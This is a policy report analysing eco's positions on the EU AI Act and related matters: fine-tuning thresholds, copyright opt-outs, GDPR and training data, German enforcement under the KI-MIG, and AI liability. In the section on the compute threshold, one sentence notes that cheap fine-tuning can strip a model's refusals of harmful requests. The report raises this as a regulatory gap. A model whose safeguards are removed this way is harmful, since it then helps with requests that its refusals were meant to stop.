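In this example, a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A software firm then fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of customer enquiries, going through them three times. The costs below assume a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for €2 an hour.

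| Training run | Tokens processed | Operations | Rough computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | €1 million |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | €330,000 |
| The firm's fine-tuning | 150 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | €10 |

The firm uses one hundred-thousandth of the original computing power, far below the threshold. It often will not know the original figure, because developers do not always publish it. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold for a model without systemic risk at one third of 10²³ operations, and the firm still uses less than one four-thousandth of that. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification.

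eco thus got its clear rule and, for ordinary fine-tuning, the result it wanted. The threshold is only indicative, and it concerns the duties for models. If the firm sells its tuned model as a recruitment tool, it still becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and whether fine-tuning also changes a product for the purposes of liability is a separate question.

Computing power is also a crude measure of danger. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with harmful requests while using far less computing power than the one-third threshold. The general exemption eco preferred would have had the same weakness.

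### Copyright and training abroad

Developers train language models on text that other people wrote. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive allows them to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has objected. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for respecting such objections.

eco has defended this opt-out since 2023. It favours robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may fetch. In its answers to a German federal and state working group, eco's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht* (2026), eco argued that nobody can obtain individual permission for billions of pieces of data. It also expected a permission system to favour global corporations over European start-ups.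 One sentence in the paper calls for an opt-in system, but apparently by mistake, since the rest of that answer argues against one.

Robots.txt is of limited use to authors. The operator of a website controls the file, so a novelist whose text appears on someone else's site cannot use it. It also has no effect on copies that a developer has already collected. In 2023 eco itself wanted discussions on making objections easier, but since then it has mostly described the existing method as proven.

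eco's position on payment has shifted further. In July 2023, it called fair compensation important and said the amount should reflect the data's value to the finished system. By February 2026, it opposed a statutory right to payment. It argued that a model's value comes from the volume and variety of its data, not from single works, and that voluntary deals between media companies and AI developers already work. Such deals show that licensing is possible, but they are weak evidence that an individual illustrator could negotiate one, because she has no comparable archive to sell and no legal department.

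In its argument about competitiveness, eco considers the companies that need training data, but the companies and authors who produce that data are also part of the German economy. Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI Act* (2024), an open letter from the cultural and media industries to the federal government, cites a ministry estimate of €106.4 billion in gross value added for the sector.

The two sides also disagree about what remains in a model after training. eco stated in its February 2026 answers that nobody can reconstruct the training data from a finished model. Three months earlier, the Munich Regional Court had ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for music. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this copying. The ruling, which was open to appeal,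 contradicts eco's general statement.

eco had asked the Code's drafters to delete safeguards against memorisation and a clause protecting the search-engine visibility of works whose owners object. The final text keeps safeguards against infringing output but only encourages companies to protect search visibility. William Fry found the final text stricter than the drafts on websites that persistently infringe copyright, because developers must exclude them rather than just make reasonable efforts to do so.

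Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* criticised this rule as too narrow, because it covers only piracy on a commercial scale. eco also criticised the Code, saying in February 2026 that it went far beyond the Act. eco was still calling it a "current draft" then, seven months after publication of the final version.

eco also wanted the Code to state that EU rules do not apply to training outside the Union. It asked for the same limit on a measure about protected content that developers had not crawled themselves, which the final Code no longer contains. Copyright is territorial, so American law normally governs copying that takes place in America. Recital 106 of the AI Act nevertheless expects anyone who places a model on the EU market to respect EU opt-outs, wherever the training took place. Otherwise a developer could gain an advantage by training in a country with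 weaker rules. A recital cannot create a duty on its own, which leaves room for dispute, but eco was wrong to present the idea as something foreign to the Act.

Lawmakers met eco's objection to full disclosure of training data by requiring providers to publish a summary rather than a list of every work. The Commission's template for this summary requires providers to name the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

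### Personal data in training

Training data also includes personal data, such as names, addresses and life stories. Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. eco wants the law to confirm that AI training can qualify as a legitimate interest. In its *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), eco welcomed a proposed Article 88c of the GDPR that would do this. It argued that developers cannot collect consent for huge or historical datasets, and that a model trained only on data from consenting people might be biased.

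The Commission put Article 88c into a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, so the AI Omnibus of July 2026 did not settle it. Under existing law, companies can already rely on legitimate interest after a case-by-case assessment. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Five days later, eco's *Association of the Internet Industry on Current Court Decision* (2025) welcomed a court decision on AI training, without naming the court, and called for a uniform interpretation across Europe.

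Germany's data protection authorities welcomed the Commission's aim of greater legal certainty and saw a need for provisions on AI in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025). The consumer federation vzbv commissioned a legal opinion, *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, which contains an alternative text for the GDPR. The dispute is therefore more about what protection a rule should give than about whether to write one.

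The GDPR does not apply to a trained model itself if the model no longer contains personal data. eco's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (August 2025) proposed treating models as anonymous if their developers use certain techniques, even where a theoretical risk of identification remains. One of these techniques is loss masking, which keeps sensitive passages out of what the model learns to predict. Another is output filtering, which blocks an answer but leaves the model unchanged.

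Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), on the staff of the federal data protection commissioner, were more sceptical. They wrote in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that developers usually cannot anonymise a model completely and reliably. eco's paper called the remaining risk low but offered little to refute them. It gave no test results and said that nobody can measure exactly how much personal material a model retains.

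eco also conceded that developers often cannot remove a person's data after training. They can block certain answers and leave the data out of the next model. This matters for legitimate interest, because the person's right to object replaces the need for consent. An objection after training comes too late to take the data out, so the right is worth much less unless people learn of the plan beforehand and have a simple way to refuse.

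### Which duties reach small companies

Whether eco's appeal to the needs of small firms is convincing depends on the duty.

| Duty | Who has it | Effect on small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation and ten-year storage | Providers of general-purpose models, with relief for open-source models | Affects those that train their own model |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | All providers of general-purpose models | Affects the same firms, with a shorter list of domains |
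| Safety framework, five-day deadline, outside evaluation and qualified staff | Providers of systemic-risk models that sign the Code | Affects very few |
| Documentation of a modification | Companies above the one-third threshold | Rarely affects ordinary fine-tuning |

The third draft contained two commitments for all providers and sixteen for those with systemic-risk models. The PhD requirement, which eco warned would burden small firms, applied only to providers of systemic-risk models, and very few of those are small. A start-up with few employees and rich investors might be one, and Samwald and colleagues allow for simplified compliance in such cases. But a company that can pay for more than 10²⁵ training operations can probably also pay for an evaluator.

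The argument is stronger for the documentation and copyright duties, which can affect a small developer with a modest model of its own. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with less than 10²³ operations generally does not count as general-purpose.

Most small firms build on other companies' models, and their interests can differ from those of eco's larger members. In the 2023 BSA statement, eco supported a formal mechanism for passing information from model developers to the businesses that use their models. In 2025, eco wanted to limit that information to what those businesses find indispensable. This would let developers keep more of their secrets, but a small firm may realize only later that it needed a detail it wasn't given.

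## Enforcement in Germany and liability for harm

The AI Act applies directly in Germany, but each member state has to choose the authorities that enforce it. The deadline was 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Germany missed it by almost a year. The cabinet adopted a draft of Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, on 11 February 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, and the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the federal states (the Länder), cleared it on 10 July. It entered into force on 29 July, the day after publication.

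### Who supervises what

A market surveillance authority checks products that are on sale or in use. It can demand documents, inspect premises and take a product off the market. The Bundesnetzagentur is this authority for AI in Germany unless the KI-MIG assigns the role to another body, which happens quite often. The table follows the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

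| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Most systems, such as recruitment software | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices or toys | The authority that already supervises the product |
| AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor |
| High-risk AI for law enforcement, border control, courts and elections | An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |
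| AI used by the Länder's own bodies, such as schools and state police | Authorities chosen by each Land |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | Authorities chosen by each Land |

The Bundesnetzagentur also runs a coordination and competence centre. The centre helps other authorities with complex decisions if they ask, but it cannot tell them what to decide. It organises their cooperation and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that concern every sector.

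eco has warned since 2024 that different authorities could reach conflicting decisions under the same rules. Suppose a firm sells the same text-analysis tool to a bank for credit decisions and to an employer for sorting job applications. BaFin supervises the first use and the Bundesnetzagentur the second. Both apply the same rules on data quality, but they could disagree on whether the same training data are good enough.

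### eco's demands and the final act

eco's *Position Paper on the implementation of the EU AI Regulation (AI Act)* (2024) dates from 10 May 2024. In it, eco asked the German government to choose an authority quickly, give it enough staff and make it the central contact for companies. It did not yet name the Bundesnetzagentur. It also opposed "gold-plating", the practice of adding national requirements to European ones.

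eco responded to the digital ministry's draft in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), published on 2 October. The association welcomed the leading role of the Bundesnetzagentur and the absence of national additions, but wanted the agency to become the only supervisor in the long run. Until then, eco wanted binding coordination between authorities, for instance through agreements or mutual recognition of decisions.

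Neither the cabinet draft of February 2026 nor the final act satisfied eco on this point. On 12 June, the day after the Bundestag vote, eco (2026) complained that the centre still had no power to issue instructions. Lawmakers had provided for a federal-state committee on AI in which the authorities can coordinate their work. eco considered this too weak, and the wording supports its complaint. The centre "can" set up the committee but does not have to, and the committee cannot settle disputes. The KI-MIG has no procedure comparable to the one in data protection law, where, as Simmons & Simmons point out, a European board resolves disagreements between national authorities.

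There are good reasons for several supervisors, and eco itself called the division understandable because some sectors have long-established authorities with specialist knowledge. An official who has examined insulin pumps for years is better placed to judge a pump's dosing software than an AI specialist who doesn't know diabetes. A manufacturer would also gain little from a single AI supervisor if it still had to deal with the medical device authority about the rest of the pump. By default, the AI Act has sector authorities supervise regulated products and financial firms, but member states may choose a different arrangement if they ensure coordination.

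There is also a constitutional objection, because the Länder run their own schools, police forces and courts, and a federal agency that could give orders to a state police force would interfere with that. The Länder also supervise the media, partly to keep the federal government away from journalism. A central power to instruct all other authorities would therefore meet much more resistance than a power to instruct only federal ones. eco's idea of mutual recognition avoids some of this problem, because no authority would be subordinate to another.

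The Länder were willing to give up some of their responsibilities, however. According to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), the Bundesrat asked on 27 March for the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in regulated products as well. Länder authorities supervise many of these products, so the change would have saved them work. It would also have brought Germany closer to the single supervisor eco wanted, but the final act kept supervision divided.

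The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, took a more favourable view of the result. In *KI-MIG*, a press release from July 2026, it welcomed the decision to bundle supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur and called for capable authorities to be set up quickly. Its members earn money by testing and certifying products, so they have an interest in the system working soon. The point about capacity is still sound, because even a perfect division of responsibilities is of little use if nobody at the responsible authority can examine a model.

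eco welcomed the evaluation that lawmakers added, and hopes to use it to strengthen the centre. The government must complete a first evaluation within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. This is only eight weeks after the postponed duties for Annex III systems begin, so there will be little experience of enforcing them. The second evaluation, due by July 2029, is more likely to show whether authorities really interpret the rules differently. It must take account of the views of companies, consumer organisations and others.

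eco's remaining requests had mixed results:

eco wanted a formal advisory board with representatives of business and civil society. Lawmakers did not create one, but the centre must regularly involve both groups, along with trade unions, researchers and the Länder. The Bundestag's digital committee plans to hold discussions with these groups twice a year, which eco also welcomed.

eco thinks authorities should respond to minor or first breaches mainly with warnings or advice, especially at the beginning. The KI-MIG contains no such rule, but it applies the general law on administrative offences, which lets an authority decide not to pursue a case. This discretion seems preferable to a guaranteed warning, which would let a company put off complying until it was warned. The KI-MIG also adds fines of up to €50,000 for breaches that the AI Act's own fines do not cover, such as failing to carry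 out a required fundamental rights assessment. Authorities cannot fine public bodies.

eco feared that a small firm might have to stop selling its product before a court had examined the case. In German administrative law, an appeal normally suspends an order unless the authority demands immediate enforcement in the public interest. Under the KI-MIG, appeals do not suspend BaFin's orders or product authorities' orders on AI in certain radio equipment and medical devices. The wording of this exception is narrower than Simmons & Simmons's description, which says it covers all products in Annex I. The normal rule still applies to a maker of recruitment software. The exception for medical devices is easy to defend because patients could be hurt while the case is in court.

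eco also wanted authorities to refrain from penalties for breaches during sandbox tests and to accept the final test reports as binding. The AI Act already rules out fines for companies that follow the agreed test plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though they remain liable for damage to others. Authorities must take the reports into account favourably but are not bound by them. eco's 2024 paper had described their effect as a presumption of conformity, which is more than the AI Act grants.

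### A stronger AI Office

Even with national coordination, German and French authorities could still interpret the same article differently. eco therefore wanted an AI Office that could act quickly, publish guidelines early and keep in close contact with national authorities on cross-border cases. In October 2025, eco added that guidelines should ideally be issued at the European level rather than by the German centre.

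The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and certain AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot from a large model developer. If a German firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the AI Office is responsible for the model and the Bundesnetzagentur for the tool. A problem in the training data may concern both authorities, so eco's request for close contact between them is sensible, especially for smaller firms. eco's papers discuss the AI Office's role in advising companies much more than its role in investigating them. An office with enough specialists to write good guidelines would also be better able to check developers' safety claims.

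### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Authorities can stop a product or fine its maker, but a person harmed by an AI system has to claim compensation separately. Under ordinary fault-based liability, she must prove that the company breached a duty and that the breach caused her damage, which is hard if the decisive events took place inside software she has never seen.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. Under Article 3, if a claim was plausible, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence, such as technical documentation or logs, as far as this was necessary and proportionate. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care in question, but the company could try to rebut this.

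Article 4 made causation easier to prove for a claimant who had established a relevant breach, for example that the provider had never checked its training data. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court could presume that it had. The claimant still had to prove that the output led to her damage. For high-risk systems, the presumption did not apply if the company showed that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. For other systems, it applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for her to prove the link between the breach and the output.

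eco's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s proposal for a Directive* (2022), dated 28 November, supported harmonised liability rules in principle and accepted that disclosure could strengthen consumers' trust. But eco wanted to wait until the AI Act was finished, because the proposal borrowed its definitions. It rejected both presumptions. They would force companies to disprove allegations, it argued, and encourage unfounded claims. A manufacturer also often cannot tell how a customer has used its product or whether the customer followed the instructions.

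Consumer organisations, including BEUC, answered that victims cannot see how the system works. This is a strong reply to eco's argument about causation, because the company has the documentation and the people who understand it. Article 4 would have helped the claimant only with the part of the causal chain inside the software, so eco overstated its effect by describing a general reversal of the burden of proof. eco's objection is more convincing where the company also lacks the information, for instance because a customer changed the system and deleted the logs.

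eco called compensation for non-material damage, such as discrimination, understandable but advised against including it. It argued that discrimination is often difficult to prove, which could lead to unjustified accusations, and that other laws already deal with it. The difficulty of proof is mainly a problem for the victim, though, since she loses if the court remains unconvinced. The proposal also left it to national law to decide which kinds of damage deserve compensation.

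eco's request on trade secrets went furthest. It wanted companies themselves to decide which parts of the evidence are trade secrets, because it feared that courts would make mistakes. This would have let a defendant decide how much protection the evidence against it receives. A judge can get technical advice and restrict access to a few people, which protects real secrets without leaving the decision to one side.

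Two years later, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) went further than eco and called for an end to the negotiations. Its position paper of 4 December 2024, *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, argued that the AI Act, the new Product Liability Directive and national law left no gap to fill. It also warned of "fishing expeditions", in which people demand internal documents hoping to find grounds to sue. The BDI conceded that Article 4 was formally not a complete reversal of the burden of proof, but said it would have the same result because a company can rarely prove that a breach had no effect.

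The two associations also disagreed about Europe's role. eco wanted more harmonisation and suggested examining whether parts of the directive could become a directly applicable regulation. The BDI opposed a regulation and wanted to leave general rules of evidence to national lawmakers. Timing may explain part of the difference, since neither the AI Act nor the new product liability rules existed when eco wrote its paper.

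In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it did so later that year. This was the outcome the BDI had asked for. eco avoided the presumptions it opposed but did not get the uniform European rules on fault that it had supported.

### The new product liability law

Under product liability, the injured person does not have to prove fault, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly extends this liability to software, including AI systems. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally.

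Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The Bundestag passed the German act in the week of 8 October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules apply from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, so Germany met the deadline. They cover products that come onto the market from that day, as PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) explained when the bill was in committee. Older products remain under the old law, under which it was disputed whether software alone counts as a product.

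eco had commented on the justice ministry's draft a year earlier. eco's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2025) welcomed uniform European rules and the ministry's close adherence to the directive. It then raised several objections.

The first complaint was that neither the directive nor the draft defined "software". This is true, but companies have more guidance than that suggests. According to a presentation by the medical technology association BVMed (2026), the government's bill covered operating systems, firmware, applications and AI systems, including those that run in the cloud, but not media files, e-books or mere source code. Borderline cases will remain, but an AI product that a company sells is unlikely to be one.

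eco also considered psychological harm too vague, because a developer can hardly foresee how a conversation with an AI system will affect each user. The directive limits the claim to medically recognised damage to health, so anger or disappointment is not enough. Proving what caused a depression can still be difficult, and a chatbot that millions of people use for personal advice makes this more than a theoretical problem.

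A business that substantially changes somebody else's product can become liable as its manufacturer, and eco complained that nobody had clarified whether fine-tuning counts as such a change. eco was right to ask for guidance, because the Commission's computing threshold for general-purpose models does not resolve the question. Product liability depends instead on how the change affects the product's safety. *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), by the DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, proposed a list of harmless changes, such as software updates that do not alter a product's functions. Such a list would help with routine updates but would not settle most cases of fine-tuning.

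eco objected to holding online platforms liable when they merely bring buyers and sellers together. It wanted them to be liable only if they act as the supplier or largely control the offer. The directive is already close to this. A platform can be liable if it gives an average consumer the impression that it sells the product itself or controls the seller, and if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU in time.

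eco's concern about disclosure resembles the one it raised in 2022, but its request had become more moderate. It now asked courts to examine proportionality, prefer other evidence where possible and keep secrets strictly confidential. It no longer wanted companies to decide what is secret. The DIHK made the stronger case for better safeguards. Under the government's bill, a court could classify documents as confidential and punish misuse with a fine of up to €100,000 or detention, but at least one person from each side would still see them. A competitor behind a lawsuit might consider €100,000 a good price for a valuable design. The DIHK therefore wanted a procedure in which only the judge or a neutral expert sees the most sensitive material, and cited France as an example. This would protect trade secrets, though the injured person would have to argue about evidence she had not read.

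eco also feared that the presumptions in the bill would make manufacturers liable almost automatically, even if they had followed the state of science and technology. But a manufacturer can rebut the presumptions. The directive also normally releases it from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

The DIHK raised a problem that small firms face and that eco's paper did not develop. If a German company builds a foreign software component into its product and the component fails, the customer will probably sue the German company. That company then has to recover its money abroad, possibly in a country whose courts do not accept product liability for software.

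### Two cases: a rejected applicant and an injured patient

A woman applies for a job, and the employer's AI software ranks her so low that nobody reads her application. She suspects that the software disadvantages women. In a second case, an app calculates an insulin dose that is far too high for a man with diabetes. He loses consciousness, falls and breaks his wrist. The app came onto the market after 9 December 2026.

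| Legal basis | Rejected applicant | Injured patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault rules | Must prove the software provider's breach and its effect on her ranking | Must prove the defect and that it caused his injury; the manufacturer then has to show that it was not at fault |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | A court could have ordered disclosure and presumed that a proven breach affected her ranking | A court could have ordered disclosure and presumed that a proven breach led to the wrong dose |
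| New product liability law | No claim for discrimination or the lost job | Can claim without proving fault, with help from disclosure and presumptions |

The patient is now in a fairly good position. If the manufacturer withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the app was defective. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or its effect would be excessively difficult, he only has to show that they are likely. The AI Liability Directive would have helped him little, so the BDI's argument that existing law suffices is convincing in his case.

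It is less convincing for the applicant. German anti-discrimination law helps her against the employer, as eco's reference to other laws suggests. If she can present facts that point to discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. But she may have only a rejection letter, and the withdrawn directive could have given her access to the missing evidence.

The AI Act offers a partial substitute. A person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Under the KI-MIG, an employer that withholds the explanation risks a fine of up to €50,000. The explanation provides less information than the test results and training records that a court could have ordered the provider to disclose. But a job applicant may learn from it whether the software or a person rejected her, and it may give her a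 first piece of evidence against the employer.
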